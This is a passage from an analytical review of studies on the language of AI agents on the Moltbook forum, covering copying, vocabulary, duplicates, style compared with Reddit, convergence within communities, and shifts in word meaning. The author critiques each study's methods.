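An agent may copy its partner's words closely and use none of them the next day. The model's weights don't change, so a new session without the copied words in its context window starts with the model's old preferences. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* therefore describes the effect of seeing peers' output as stateless, like the effect of any other text in the prompt.

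None of the experiments above shows that copying lasts. Usman and Williamson compared final posts that agents wrote while they could still see the feed. A further round without the feed would have shown whether the agents kept the shared words. Blevins found no consistent change in how closely ChatGPT followed its users from one turn to the next. Strong copying can even reduce similarity across a population, since a model that mirrors many different users will write slightly differently with each.

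Copied words can outlast a session if software loads the old text into a new one, for example from stored notes or an old thread. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents developed a new language in a team game, and the researchers then replaced one of them with a newcomer. The newcomer first saw messages and actions from the team's earlier rounds, so it encountered the language as text in its context window.

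A forum can also preserve a word that none of its agents remembers. Suppose an agent uses "drift" in 90% of its posts if it has just read a post containing the word, and in 10% otherwise. If every agent reads one random recent post before writing, the share x of posts containing "drift" settles at 50%, the solution of x = 0.1 + 0.8x. If every agent reads five, the share settles at about 90%. An agent that left and returned with an empty context window would use the word in 10% of its posts until it read a post containing it, even if the word was still common on the forum.

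When copying is weaker, the share barely rises. If the two rates are 5% and 1%, and agents still read five posts, it settles at about 1.2%, compared with 1% if agents read nothing. Real forums may be closer to this case, since *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li and colleagues) found no lasting influence of this kind on Moltbook.

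## Moltbook compared with Reddit

Moltbook copied Reddit's layout. If its agents had settled into a common way of writing, their posts should resemble one another more than people's posts on Reddit do. Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook's first two weeks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses a snapshot from 4 February. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) and *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compare text from Moltbook with text from Reddit.

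| Study | Moltbook sample | Dates in 2026 | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 13,875 posts, 115,031 comments | 27–31 January | Published figures only |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 122,438 posts | up to 4 February | No human sample |
| Hadad and colleagues | 20,000 posts, without the shortest and longest | 31 January–10 February | 20,000 Reddit posts from before 2018 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 9,530 posts, 64,369 comments in five submolts | 27 January–9 February | 10,680 posts, 179,158 comments in subreddits with the same names, on the same dates |

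### Rich vocabulary in each post, narrow vocabulary overall

Two of these studies seem to contradict each other on how formulaic agents' text is. Li, Ma and colleagues calculated the type-token ratio of each post and found a median of 0.825, with a quarter of the posts scoring 0.923 or more. They concluded that agents rarely rely on formulaic phrasing. Holtz, however, concluded that agents' text may be more formulaic than ordinary English.

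Short posts explain much of the high ratio of different words to total words, as Li, Ma and colleagues partly acknowledge. A quarter of the posts had 26 words or fewer, and a quarter had 24 different words or fewer. Dividing 24 by 26 gives 0.923, the same as the upper quartile of the ratio. The upper quartiles for length and vocabulary are 138 words and 100 different words, and dividing 100 by 138 gives 0.72.

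Holtz instead pooled all 9.6 million words and fitted Zipf's law, which states that a word's frequency is proportional to 1/r^a, where r is the word's rank from most to least common. Holtz estimated a at 1.70 and gives about 1.0 as typical for English. At 1.70, the tenth most common word appears about a fiftieth as often as the most common one, compared with a tenth as often when a is 1.

Both findings can be true, because one describes single posts and the other the whole collection. Suppose a script posts the same message a thousand times, and the message has 50 words, 41 of them different. Each copy has a type-token ratio of 0.82, so the vocabulary of any single post looks rich. But the pooled text has 50,000 words and only 41 different ones.

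The exponent of 1.70 is also weaker evidence of formulaic writing than it looks. Under Zipf's law, the word of rank r in a text of n words has an expected count proportional to n/r^a. That count falls to about 1 at a rank proportional to n^(1/a), so for a above 1 the number of different words grows roughly as n^(1/a). Heaps' law writes this growth as n^b, so an exponent of 1.70 corresponds to b = 0.59, which is within the range of 0.53 to 0.61 that Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues found in human text. The usual Zipf exponent of 1 describes common words, and rarer words fall off faster, so a line fitted to the whole vocabulary can easily be steeper than 1 for people too. Holtz does not say how the fit weighted common and rare words.

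Goyal and colleagues offer a better test because they used the same measure on both forums. Posts had an average type-token ratio of 0.73 on each, and their average lengths were similar (224 words for agents and 230 for people). The spread of ratios differed somewhat. At one point on the scale, the share of posts with a lower ratio differed by 21 percentage points between the forums. Comments had an average ratio of 0.86 on Moltbook and 0.88 on Reddit, but agents' comments were longer (74 words on average against 45), which alone would lower their ratio.

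In samples grouped by length, Hadad and colleagues found a higher share of distinct words within posts on Moltbook than on Reddit. They also compressed each post with gzip and found that posts from the two forums were about equally compressible. Among shorter posts, agents' text was slightly harder to compress, but the gap narrowed after about 25 sentences.

This was unexpected, because the models' text was easier to compress than human text in the researchers' other two comparisons. One compared people's and models' continuations of the same passages, and the other compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model partly rewrote from Wikipedia. Hadad and colleagues suggest that forum posts are too short for regularities to build up, and that prompts for casual conversation may make the text less regular. Their Reddit posts date from before 2018, which largely avoids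 machine-written text, but they do not match Moltbook in age or dates.

None of these results rules out a narrow vocabulary across posts. Hadad and colleagues compressed each post separately, so a thousand copies of one message would get the same score as a thousand different messages that were equally compressible.

### Copies and near copies

Holtz found that 34.1% of messages from Moltbook's first days were exact duplicates, ignoring capitalization. The most common message, a complaint about how much text agents produce, appeared 2,623 times. An advertisement for a cryptocurrency named after the US president appeared 2,050 times, and a slightly different version appeared another 715 times.

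Holtz attributes 16.1% of all messages to seven templates, but the counts listed for them add up to 9,639, about 7.5% of the 128,906 posts and comments. Messages may therefore be less concentrated in a few templates than Holtz reports. The discrepancy doesn't affect the share of exact duplicates.

Phrase counts are even easier to distort than message counts. One four-word sentence, repeated end to end, produced about 81,000 two-word sequences, and a request for cryptocurrency produced about 43,500 repeated sequences. A few very long messages could account for totals like these. Holtz could not tell whether such loops came from coordinated spam, which someone would have planned, or from models stuck repeating themselves.

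After removing exact duplicates, Holtz compared random pairs of messages by the share of words they had in common. The average was 0.041, and only 0.20% of pairs scored above 0.5. Holtz concluded that agents copied templates word for word and rarely adapted them.

That conclusion is too strong, because a group of similar messages makes up a much smaller share of pairs than of messages. If 1% of messages are variants of one template, only 0.01% of random pairs consist of two such variants. Twenty templates of that size would cover a fifth of distinct messages, but only 0.20% of random pairs would contain two variants of the same template. Finding adapted templates requires comparing each message with its nearest neighbours instead of with random messages.

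The study did not count duplicates on Reddit, where bots and running jokes also produce copies. Moltbook's duplicate share of 34.1% is high for ordinary conversation, but without a Reddit figure it doesn't show how much agents differ from people. The study also covers only three and a half days, when Moltbook had little control over spam.

### Fifteen answers to the same post

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) compared the meaning of comments by embedding the first 15 in each thread and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs. The study used 120 Reddit threads from before ChatGPT's release and 483 Moltbook threads on the same four broad subjects. It also had GPT-5.2 agents continue the Reddit threads, either without a persona or with one of 68 personas based on real Reddit users' writing styles.

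| Subject | People on Reddit | Agents on Moltbook | Simulated agents with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.253 | 0.328 | 0.447 |
| Gaming | 0.220 | 0.272 | 0.458 |
| Relationships | 0.245 | 0.334 | 0.521 |
| Entertainment | 0.180 | 0.312 | 0.406 |
| Overall | 0.225 | 0.321 | 0.458 |

Without personas, the simulated agents' comments had an average similarity of 0.541. Personas therefore made one model's comments more diverse, but by this measure they were still about twice as similar to each other as people's comments were. Length doesn't explain that gap, since comments by agents with personas averaged 36 words and people's averaged 34.

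Moltbook's position between the two groups is harder to interpret. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that its threads are more varied than the simulated ones because its agents run on several models and its communities grow around agents' own interests. They also warn that Moltbook's agents answered different posts from the people on Reddit, whereas the simulated agents answered the same ones. Some of the Moltbook posts may have invited more uniform replies. Moltbook's comments were also twice as long as the human ones, at 68 words. Spam could shift the average similarity in either direction, because copies of one advertisement in a thread raise it and unrelated advertisements lower it.

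Even in a properly matched comparison, a gap between Moltbook and Reddit would be weak evidence of whether commenters influenced one another. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and half of the posts with comments received their first within 24 seconds. Most comments answered the post directly. Agents that respond to the same post are writing about the same subject and often run on the same model, so their comments can be similar even if none has read the others.

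### What agents write about

Li, Ma and colleagues sorted the titles of 106,136 English posts into 150 clusters and grouped the clusters by hand into six themes. Consciousness and identity accounted for 31% of posts, code and automation for 22%, tokens and markets for 18%, greetings and community rituals for 16%, security for 8%, and help for human owners for 5%.

The share of posts about identity depends heavily on how they are counted. Holtz reports that 68.1% of distinct messages contained at least one identity keyword, but the keywords include "think", "feel" and "experience", so "I think the server is down" would count as a message about identity. Exame's narrower search for terms about consciousness and existence matched only 5.4% of posts from the viral phase. The two figures measure different things, and neither is accompanied by a figure for human posts obtained in the same way.

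Moltbook's topics nonetheless differ clearly from Reddit's. Within the four subjects that Chakraborty and colleagues compared, the topics found only among people were about particular devices, television programmes, dating problems and games, while those found only on Moltbook were about AI systems, including memory, authorship and trust. Even threads about entertainment and relationships often turned into discussions of what it means to be an AI.

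This could happen without any agreement among the agents. Parents on a forum for new parents write about babies, and every participant on Moltbook was told that it was a forum for agents. Training data also contains much fiction and philosophy about thinking machines. Holtz describes the phrase "my human", which occurred at a rate of about 94 per 1,000 messages, as a norm that emerged on the platform. The phrase may have spread there, but agents may also have used it from the start because of their models or the joining instructions. Comparing new agents' first posts with their later ones would help separate these explanations, but the study does not do this.

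Subjects also differed between submolts. In the snapshot, 73% of posts in "philosophy" were about consciousness and identity, and 71% of those in "clawnch" were about tokens and markets. The submolt "general" held 70.2% of all posts and contained a mixture of themes.

### A different style, and recognisable individuals

Goyal and colleagues compared five pairs of communities: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and "offmychest", where people describe personal troubles. They matched the submolts and subreddits by name and date, but the submolts were new, unlike the subreddits.

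The comparison used counts of words from standard lists of emotions, pronouns and other categories. "I" and related words made up 1.8% of the words in agents' posts and 6.6% of the words in people's posts. Agents' posts also contained 64% fewer words for negative emotions and 91% fewer swear words. Agents used longer words and a more formal style than people did. The gaps were largest in "technology" and "offmychest" and smallest in the two philosophical communities, where people also write abstractly.

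Part of the difference may come from posts that are not in English. These made up about 11% of the 4 February snapshot, and Goyal and colleagues do not mention removing them. A post in Chinese contains almost no words from an English word list, so it registers almost no emotion words, pronouns or grammar words. If 11% of posts in the five submolts were in other languages, this could explain up to about two fifths of the shortage of grammar words in agents' posts, but not the much larger shortage of "I".

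The simplest explanation for a shared polished style is that companies train their models to answer calmly and politely, so agents would write that way from their first day. To look for signs that communities were becoming alike, Goyal and colleagues also compared the five submolts with one another. They took the 200 most distinctive words of each community and measured the overlap between every pair. On average, two submolts shared about 101 of these words, while two subreddits shared about 72. A program that guessed which of the five communities a text came from was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit.

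Moltbook's communities appeared to have converged on a common vocabulary only when the analysis included agents who wrote in more than one of them. Such agents were common: 33.8% had written in at least two of the five submolts, compared with 0.5% of people in the subreddits. When the researchers kept only authors who wrote in a single community, the result reversed.

| Measure | Moltbook, all authors | Reddit, all authors | Moltbook, one community only | Reddit, one community only |
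|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the community | 60.3% | 74.1% | 80.2% | 73.5% |
| Overlap of distinctive words (0 to 1) | 0.340 | 0.221 | 0.194 | 0.253 |

Much of the similarity between submolts therefore came from the same accounts writing in several places. The result is strong, but the agents that stayed in one submolt may differ from the others in more than where they posted. For example, an agent built only to discuss trading will stay in "trading" and use trading terms because of its instructions, so its distinctive vocabulary isn't evidence that the community developed its own.

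Individual agents were also easier to recognise than people. A program choosing among 50 authors from one forum identified the author of a text 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. Active agents had written far more, but with only ten texts per author the scores were still 80.0% and 30.4%. Part of the difference could come from subject matter or repeated advertisements. A version that used only eight features of style, such as sentence length and the rate of questions, also did better on Moltbook, scoring 48.6% there and 14.7% on Reddit.

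The program could readily tell the agents apart, which suggests that each keeps to its own writing habits rather than sharing one style, as one would expect from fixed instructions and self-repetition. However, the test covers only very active accounts. In a plot of style, most agents lay close together and a smaller number lay far outside the main group, so many ordinary agents may be much harder to tell apart than those tested.

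### Human prompts, scripts and multiple accounts

All these comparisons treat Moltbook accounts as agents, but the data don't show who decided what each account would write. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li studied this problem using the intervals between posts. An agent that wakes on a timer tends to post at regular intervals, while occasional commands from a person make the intervals irregular. According to Goyal and colleagues, Li found that only a minority of active agents were autonomous.

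Regular posting intervals are useful evidence that an agent is acting autonomously, but not proof. A simple script can post every 30 minutes without a language model, and an autonomous agent may leave irregular gaps because it finds nothing to answer. Whether a person triggers each post or only writes the system prompt once matters a great deal for judging coordination. If 500 owners read about a strange post in the news and ask their agents to write about the same topic, the posts will cluster because of the owners' choices. Goyal and colleagues argue that the distinction makes little difference for a study of public discourse, since a model produces the language either way.

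Some posts may not need a model. A script can mint a token (create units of a cryptocurrency) by repeatedly posting a fixed command with only a number changed. Holtz's memecoin advertisements are also easy to automate. An operator with many accounts can post the same text from several of them, so that it appears to have many independent authors. The following effects are expected from how the measures work.

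| Source of text | Vocabulary | Repetition | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who prompt individual posts | Wider if owners supply varied material | Lower, unless owners paste the same text | More clustered when owners follow the same news |
| Token scripts | High ratio in each short post, narrow overall | Much higher | More clustered around tokens |
| One operator with many accounts | More alike across accounts | Higher, and apparently from many authors | More clustered around the operator's aims |
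| One very active account | Narrower overall | Higher if the account repeats itself | More clustered around its usual subject |

Very active accounts strongly influenced the totals. In the five submolts, the top 1% of authors wrote 47.7% of all text, compared with 13.5% in the subreddits. The busiest account wrote 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, an average of about one every five minutes, while the busiest person on Reddit wrote 216. The concentration varies with the sample and the measure. In *MoltGraph* (2026), a 30-day dataset built for detecting coordinated agents, the top 1% accounted for 29% of engagement.

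Goyal and colleagues checked whether very active accounts produced the differences in style between Moltbook and Reddit. They repeated the comparison with at most 10, 25 or 50 texts per author, and again without the most active 1% of authors on each forum. The main differences remained, although some shrank. For grammar words in comments, the gap fell from 0.99 to 0.74 standard deviations with at most 10 texts per author.

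An operator who spreads 1,000 advertisements over 100 accounts stays within a limit of ten per author, so all of them remain in the sample. Removing them would require knowing which accounts share an owner, and Goyal and colleagues had no information about the agents' prompts, models or degree of autonomy.

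## Whether agents on Moltbook adapt or similar agents gather

Comparing Moltbook with Reddit at one moment can show that agents write alike, but not whether they became alike by reading one another. Testing that requires following agents and submolts over time. Li, Li and Zhou followed the whole forum from its launch to 8 February 2026, and Li, Han and colleagues followed 42 submolts until early May. Neither study found that agents lastingly adapt to one another. Some submolts in the longer study did become more uniform, and the researchers think this is because similar agents gathered there.

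### The first twelve days

Li, Li and Zhou's collection contains 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments. By their measures, the forum as a whole did not converge. New phrases appeared rapidly at first and then at a slower, steady rate, while old ones kept disappearing, though some turnover is expected in any growing collection. The average of each day's post vectors soon stopped moving, as it would on any busy forum, but individual posts from different days remained dissimilar.

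Each post's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours rose for three days and then levelled off. Growth alone would produce the early rise, because it gave each post far more potential neighbours. Only 19 agents took part in comment exchanges on 28 January, compared with more than 23,000 on 4 February. But the levelling off shows that posts did not keep forming tighter groups, at least over a few days.

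For each agent with at least ten posts, the researchers then split the posts into an earlier and a later half and compared the two halves' average vectors. Most agents changed little, and the most active agents changed least. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the forum's overall average as towards it.

Busy agents may look more stable only because their averages include more posts, just as daily averages look steadier on a busy forum. If an agent never changes and its posts have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, the averages of the two halves of its posts will have a cosine of about 0.83 with 5 posts in each half, and about 0.98 with 50. Li, Li and Zhou mention small samples as a possible reason for the variation among less active agents.

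Agents could also adapt without moving towards the forum's average. An agent that joined the "trading" submolt and picked up its members' terms would move towards that submolt's average, and perhaps away from the forum's.

### Whether votes change what agents write

To test whether agents respond to votes, Li, Li and Zhou compared ten consecutive posts by an agent with its next ten. From the first ten they took the three posts with the highest net votes and the three with the lowest. An agent that responds to votes should move closer to its popular posts and further from its unpopular ones, so they calculated

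net progress = change in distance from the unpopular posts − change in distance from the popular posts

Suppose an agent's first ten posts are an average distance of 0.20 from both the popular and the unpopular posts, and its next ten are 0.15 from the popular posts and 0.25 from the unpopular ones. Its net progress is 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10.

An agent's writing also changes for reasons other than votes, so the researchers shuffled the votes among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real scores centred on zero and overlapped almost completely with the shuffled ones. Comparing n-grams instead of embeddings gave the same result.

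This is good evidence that votes did not steer agents on Moltbook, but weaker evidence that agents ignore feedback in general, because the votes gave them little to learn from. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that 53.9% of posts up to 9 March had no upvotes. If five of an agent's ten posts have a score of zero, the choice of the three "least popular" is arbitrary. A post's upvotes also had almost no correlation with its length or whether it contained a link.

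People do not always respond to approval either. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), Reddit awards did not appear to change the recipients' writing over the next 12 hours, except that positive tone fell after awards that a bot said it had given at random.

In *MoltNet*, by contrast, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) see signs that social rewards such as upvotes draw agents away from their stated personas. They compared the profile descriptions of 9,214 agents with what each agent posted before and after its most upvoted post. For 71% of the agents, the later posts resembled the description less, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

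But the fall may have little to do with votes. In the same data, agents' similarity to their descriptions declined over time, from 0.509 on their first day to 0.476 by their seventh. Posts that minted tokens made up 57% of the collection, and an agent that started minting after its most popular post would move away from its description regardless of its votes. Repeating the calculation around a randomly chosen post would show how large a fall to expect without any reward. Li, Li and Zhou measured movement towards what other agents upvoted, which is different from movement away from a description.

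### Before and after a comment

In the other test of influence, Li, Li and Zhou took a post that an agent had commented on and measured how similar it was to the 20 posts the agent wrote before the comment and the 20 it wrote afterwards. If the agent had learned something from the post, it should be more similar to the agent's later posts than to the earlier ones. For comparison, they did the same with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on, since news might affect every agent's writing at once.

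On average, similarity did not rise after a comment, and the results largely overlapped with those for random posts. The researchers concluded that agents interact without influencing one another.

The test could easily miss a small effect. Moltbook had 6.3 comments for every post in this period. At that ratio, an agent writes about 250 comments for every 40 posts, and each comment would need to have a detectable effect that the others don't obscure. Three accounts also wrote a quarter of all comments. If they posted often enough to be included in the test, the result may largely describe a few automated commenters.

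Agents' choice of what to comment on can also hide influence. Suppose an agent comments on a post about aphids while it is writing about aphids itself, then moves on to compost. The change of topic makes its later writing less similar to the post, which could outweigh any increase in similarity caused by the exchange. Comparing with random posts doesn't correct for this, because the agent didn't choose them. A better comparison would use posts that were just as similar to the agent's earlier writing but that it didn't comment on.

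A comment also doesn't prove that the agent engaged with the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a trained classifier to label how comments relate to posts, and it detected no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) warns that reply links show association, not causal intent.

Within a thread, agents may influence one another more. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments were hostile under posts that were hostile towards another agent, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Models' tendency to continue in the tone of their context window probably explains part of this difference, though a provocative subject could also produce hostile comments without any influence between agents. The effect of a thread's tone could disappear as soon as the thread leaves the window, in which case it would not show up in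 an average over the next 20 posts.

Li, Li and Zhou also found no lasting leaders whose language others might have copied. They ranked agents each day by the comments each received, giving more weight to comments from highly ranked agents, and the top agents kept changing. The researchers also posted 45 requests for the names of influential agents or notable posts. Of these requests, 15 received comments, and only one received a valid recommendation.

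### Forty-two submolts

In the longer study, Li, Han and colleagues examined individual communities, where adaptation might be easier to see. They chose submolts with at least 50 agents, 500 posts, 8 active weeks and an average of half a comment per post, and left out "general" because it has no particular subject. The remaining 42 submolts contain 377,018 posts, about 12% of the archive. They report 18 weekly measurements, although the stated dates span only 100 days, about 15 calendar weeks.

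The average cosine between posts rose in 23 submolts, significantly so in 12 after correction for the number of tests. It fell significantly in 8. Across a random sample of posts from all 42 submolts, it fell by 0.003 a week. The table shows the three steepest significant rises and the three steepest significant falls. (The submolt "usdc" is named after a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar.)

| Submolt | Agents | Change in average cosine per week | Agents who first posted in the second half of the period |
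|---|---|---|---|
| usdc | 1,209 | +0.045 | 2% |
| agentinfrastructure | 97 | +0.022 | 18% |
| dev | 213 | +0.017 | 29% |
| memory | 1,352 | −0.006 | 72% |
| emergence | 727 | −0.006 | 52% |
| introductions | 10,847 | −0.007 | 34% |

Smaller submolts tended to converge faster, though size explained only 11% of the variation. The average includes pairs of posts by the same account, so a submolt can also appear to converge because a few repetitive accounts write a growing share of its posts. This is a particular concern for small submolts and for "usdc", where almost no new agents arrived in the second half of the period. Repeating the analysis with one post per agent each week would show how much of the rise remains.

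Meanwhile, the submolts' vocabularies became less alike. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between two submolts rose from 0.39 to 0.52. It rose for 816 of the 861 pairs, and rose significantly for 443 of them. In "agentinfrastructure", for example, general technical words gave way to regulatory terms. Some of the rise may come from falling traffic, because smaller samples inflate this measure. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the number of posts per day on Moltbook fell by 48% around 1 March. Comparing equal numbers of words from each submolt every week would remove this effect.

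### The agents who stayed

If agents gradually adapt to a community, the ones who stay longest should become more alike. Li, Han and colleagues therefore recalculated the trends using only agents who were active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. They could do this for 31 submolts, and most of the trends were flat or negative. None of the submolts that had converged overall showed a significant rise in similarity among these agents.

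The test has little statistical power in small communities. Agents with at least three posts stayed for less than four weeks on average, so few can have stayed for ten weeks. If a tenth of the 97 agents in "agentinfrastructure" stayed that long, the trend would be estimated from nine or ten writers, and only a steep rise would be statistically significant. Still, too little data should make the estimates erratic rather than consistently low, so the flat and negative trends are evidence against strong, gradual adaptation.

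These results count much less against quick adaptation. People on the beer forums adapted mostly early in their membership. An agent can load dozens of posts into its context window before writing its first one, so it could adopt a community's terms on the first day and never change again. A trend measured only after that day would be flat. The test also compares long-standing agents with one another instead of with their own earlier posts. Agents that each followed the community to new subjects would have adapted without necessarily becoming more alike.

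### The agents who arrived

Li, Han and colleagues propose that agents join communities (submolts) whose language already matches their own. They tested this by comparing the first post of each agent that began posting after the fourth week with the average of the submolt it appeared in. Over 21,849 pairs of newcomer and submolt, the mean cosine similarity was 0.47, compared with 0.34 between the same posts and a random other submolt. Newcomers were closer to their own submolt in 41 of the 42 submolts.

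An agent's first post in a submolt is poor evidence of how it wrote before it arrived, because the agent wrote the post for that submolt. If one agent posted about passwords in "cybersecurity" and chords in "music", each post would fit its submolt even though the agent's style had not drawn it to either. The agent may also have read the submolt first and adjusted its wording, so the similarity on arrival could itself result from adaptation. A stricter test would compare posts that newcomers had previously written elsewhere.

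The researchers checked whether agents' public profile descriptions explain the result. Descriptions accounted for only 5.6% of the variation in similarity on arrival, and even agents with uninformative descriptions wrote first posts that were 0.10 closer to their own submolt than to another. Profiles are therefore unlikely to explain the match. But agents may still have written their posts to fit the submolt's subject, since an agent with an empty profile can also stay on topic.

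The archive doesn't include agents' system prompts, which is a more serious gap because a system prompt can determine both how an agent writes and where it posts. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents with known instructions on Moltbook for a week. An agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per message, while one told to explain things averaged 261. An agent told to argue posted in seven submolts, favoring those about philosophy and AI. Each setting had only one agent, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but a range from 9 to 261 words is hard to explain by chance alone.

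Similar agents may gather in particular submolts because their operators' instructions led them there. In that case "self-selection" is a misleading name, because the operators did part of the sorting.

Evidence on how well agents match their communities is also mixed. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 broad topics and found that 92.5% of the submolts with enough posts contained a wide mixture of topics. They also found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a submolt that matched their profile. These figures make it doubtful that agents sort themselves strongly by subject, although broad categories can hide real differences, since "AI and technology" covers both sensor faults and machine consciousness.

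A more basic difficulty is that newcomers who fit in make a community more uniform only if they are closer to its average than the agents already there, or if each new group fits better than the last. Li, Han and colleagues argue that the match improves as submolts become more distinctive, but a mean of 0.47 over all newcomers does not measure change. In their own data, submolts with a higher share of late newcomers converged less. The researchers suggest that a stable core helps a community develop a common language, which is plausible but gives newcomers a smaller role in convergence.

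### The agents who left

Uniformity could also rise because agents who don't fit in leave sooner. Li, Han and colleagues split 12,140 agents into two halves by how closely their posts matched their submolt's average. The closer half stayed for an average of 3.69 weeks and the other half for 3.40, a difference of about two days. The closer half also wrote more posts a week, 8.1 compared with 6.8.

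This would change a submolt's makeup only slightly. If equal numbers of both kinds of agent keep arriving, the closer kind will make up 3.69/(3.69 + 3.40), or 52%, of the agents present at any time. Because it also posts more often, it will write about 56% of the posts. These shares then stay the same, so a constant gap in retention cannot keep making the submolt more uniform for months.

Part of the gap may also come from how the study measures fit. It compares each post with the average of all other posts in the submolt that week, including those by the same agent. An agent that posts often pulls the average towards its own writing, so it will seem to fit in better.

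Votes could strengthen the effect if they encouraged agents who fit in to stay. Posts closer to their submolt's average received higher scores, but the difference was tiny. In the fitted model, a cosine similarity to the average that is 0.1 higher is associated with an increase of about 3% in the score plus one, which is less than a third of a vote for a post with a score of 9.

### Four robustness checks

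Li, Han and colleagues tested their results in four ways. In one test, they shuffled the scores within each submolt, and the association between votes and fit fell almost to zero. The association is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but it could arise because better posts both earn more votes and stay closer to the subject.

Posts could also converge because their range of subjects narrows, so the researchers divided each submolt's posts into five topics and repeated the analysis within each. Similarity rose in 103 of the 170 topics, and the rise was significant in 27. Some convergence therefore remains within topics, but five topics per submolt are too few to hold the subject constant, because posts in a topic about sensors, for example, can still narrow to calibration.

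To remove changes that affect the whole platform, such as a new model, they subtracted each week's overall average vector from every post. This raised the number of submolts with rising similarity from 23 to 32. But the subtraction can make a submolt appear to converge when only posts elsewhere have changed. Suppose the posts in an unchanging submolt have an average cosine similarity of 0.30, and half of what they share is common to the whole platform. After the subtraction, their average similarity is about 0.18. If the platform diversifies until only a sixth of what they share is common to it, the result rises to about 0.26.

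The last check shuffled the dates of the posts within each submolt 1,000 times. In 22 submolts, the real trend was steeper than in any of the shuffles. But these 22 include "technology", where similarity rose by only 0.0008 a week and the original analysis found no significant trend (p = 0.56). The test is probably too lenient, because shuffling spreads bursts of similar posts evenly over the weeks, while real weeks differ a great deal.

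None of the checks accounts for hidden system prompts or distinguishes agents that repeat themselves from agents that resemble one another. They support the claim that some submolts became more uniform, but they give weaker support to the explanation that similar agents gathered there.

### How a platform can diversify while its forums converge

The studies by Li, Li and Zhou and by Li, Han and colleagues are compatible, because most pairs of posts on a large platform come from different communities. With 40 submolts of equal size, only 1 pair in 40, or 2.5%, comes from the same submolt. If similarity within submolts rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while similarity between them falls from 0.20 to 0.19, the average for the whole platform falls from about 0.203 to 0.195, even though every submolt has become much more uniform.

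The studies also cover different lengths of time. In the 42 submolts, similarity rose by an average of 0.004 a week. At that rate, it would have risen by less than 0.01 during the twelve days Li, Li and Zhou studied, too little to notice in a plot of daily distributions.

Feng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether groups of similar posts reflected a norm, and found a clear norm in 130 of 189 submolts. But the model also labelled as norms some groups that consisted almost entirely of token-minting commands. A script can produce these, so a recurring format doesn't show that agents adopted it from one another.

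Lai and colleagues found that regularly active agents' output became slightly more similar to other agents' over the weeks. This is closer to evidence of adaptation, because it concerns individual agents and not only changes in membership. However, a new model or new instructions from Moltbook could have a similar effect. Many agents fetch instruction files from Moltbook every 30 minutes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that some changes to these files altered behaviour almost at once. After a limit on new agents took effect on 8 February, the average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 33 to 4.

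Lasting adaptation is at least technically possible for some agents. Li, Han and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as apparently lacking explicit long-term memory. But most of the agents that Wilson and colleagues ran kept one continuous session, in which the software summarised older text when the context window filled up. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether these agents adapted to their communities. A similar experiment could test this by randomly assigning agents with identical instructions to different submolts, then measuring whether their language grows apart and whether the differences persist when they all later write in the same place.

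## Whether shared words keep a shared meaning

A word can spread across a forum without becoming a convention, because agents may use it to mean different things. Suppose five of ten agents use "ghost edit" for a change to an outdated copy of a file, and the other five use it for a change that nobody logged. Counts of vocabulary and phrase turnover would show agreement, but an agent that assumed others meant the same thing by the term would be wrong about half the time.

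In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined whether words on Moltbook keep their meaning from week to week. More than 521 agents in over 80 submolts took up "crustafarian", the word for a follower of a religion that agents founded on the forum. "Moltspay", apparently the name of a payment service for agents, also stayed in frequent use. The researchers argue that both words persisted but their meanings shifted because nothing on the forum tied later uses to earlier ones.

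### Measuring a change of meaning

Lin and colleagues inferred a word's meaning from the words around it. They used Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from up to five words on either side, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

Vectors from separate training runs are not comparable, because each run orients them arbitrarily. The vector for "sensor" could change completely between two weeks even if everyone kept using the word the same way. The researchers therefore trained one model, called the compass, on all of a forum's text. For each week, they copied the compass and trained the copy further on that week's text alone. Because the copies share a starting point, their vectors are comparable.

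They calculated three measures from these vectors:

- Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a word's vectors in two successive weeks, averaged over words and weeks.
- Neighbour overlap compares a word's 25 nearest words in two successive weeks. It is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. If 10 words stay on the list, the overlap is 10/40, or 0.25.
- Autocorrelation is the correlation between a word's drift and its next drift, averaged over the 200 words with the highest drift on each forum. (Some of these words occurred too rarely to include.)

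The researchers treat autocorrelation as a sign of a community's memory. They argue that if established usage limits how far a word can drift, its drift in one week should depend on its drift the week before.

They compared eight weeks on Moltbook with eight weeks on eight subreddits, and with 171 months on PTT, a Taiwanese discussion forum.

| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit | PTT |
|---|---|---|---|
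| Drift | 0.226 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.268 | 0.384 | 0.332 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.167 | 0.313 | 0.622 |
| p-value of the autocorrelation | 0.41 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

### Did words on Moltbook change meaning faster?

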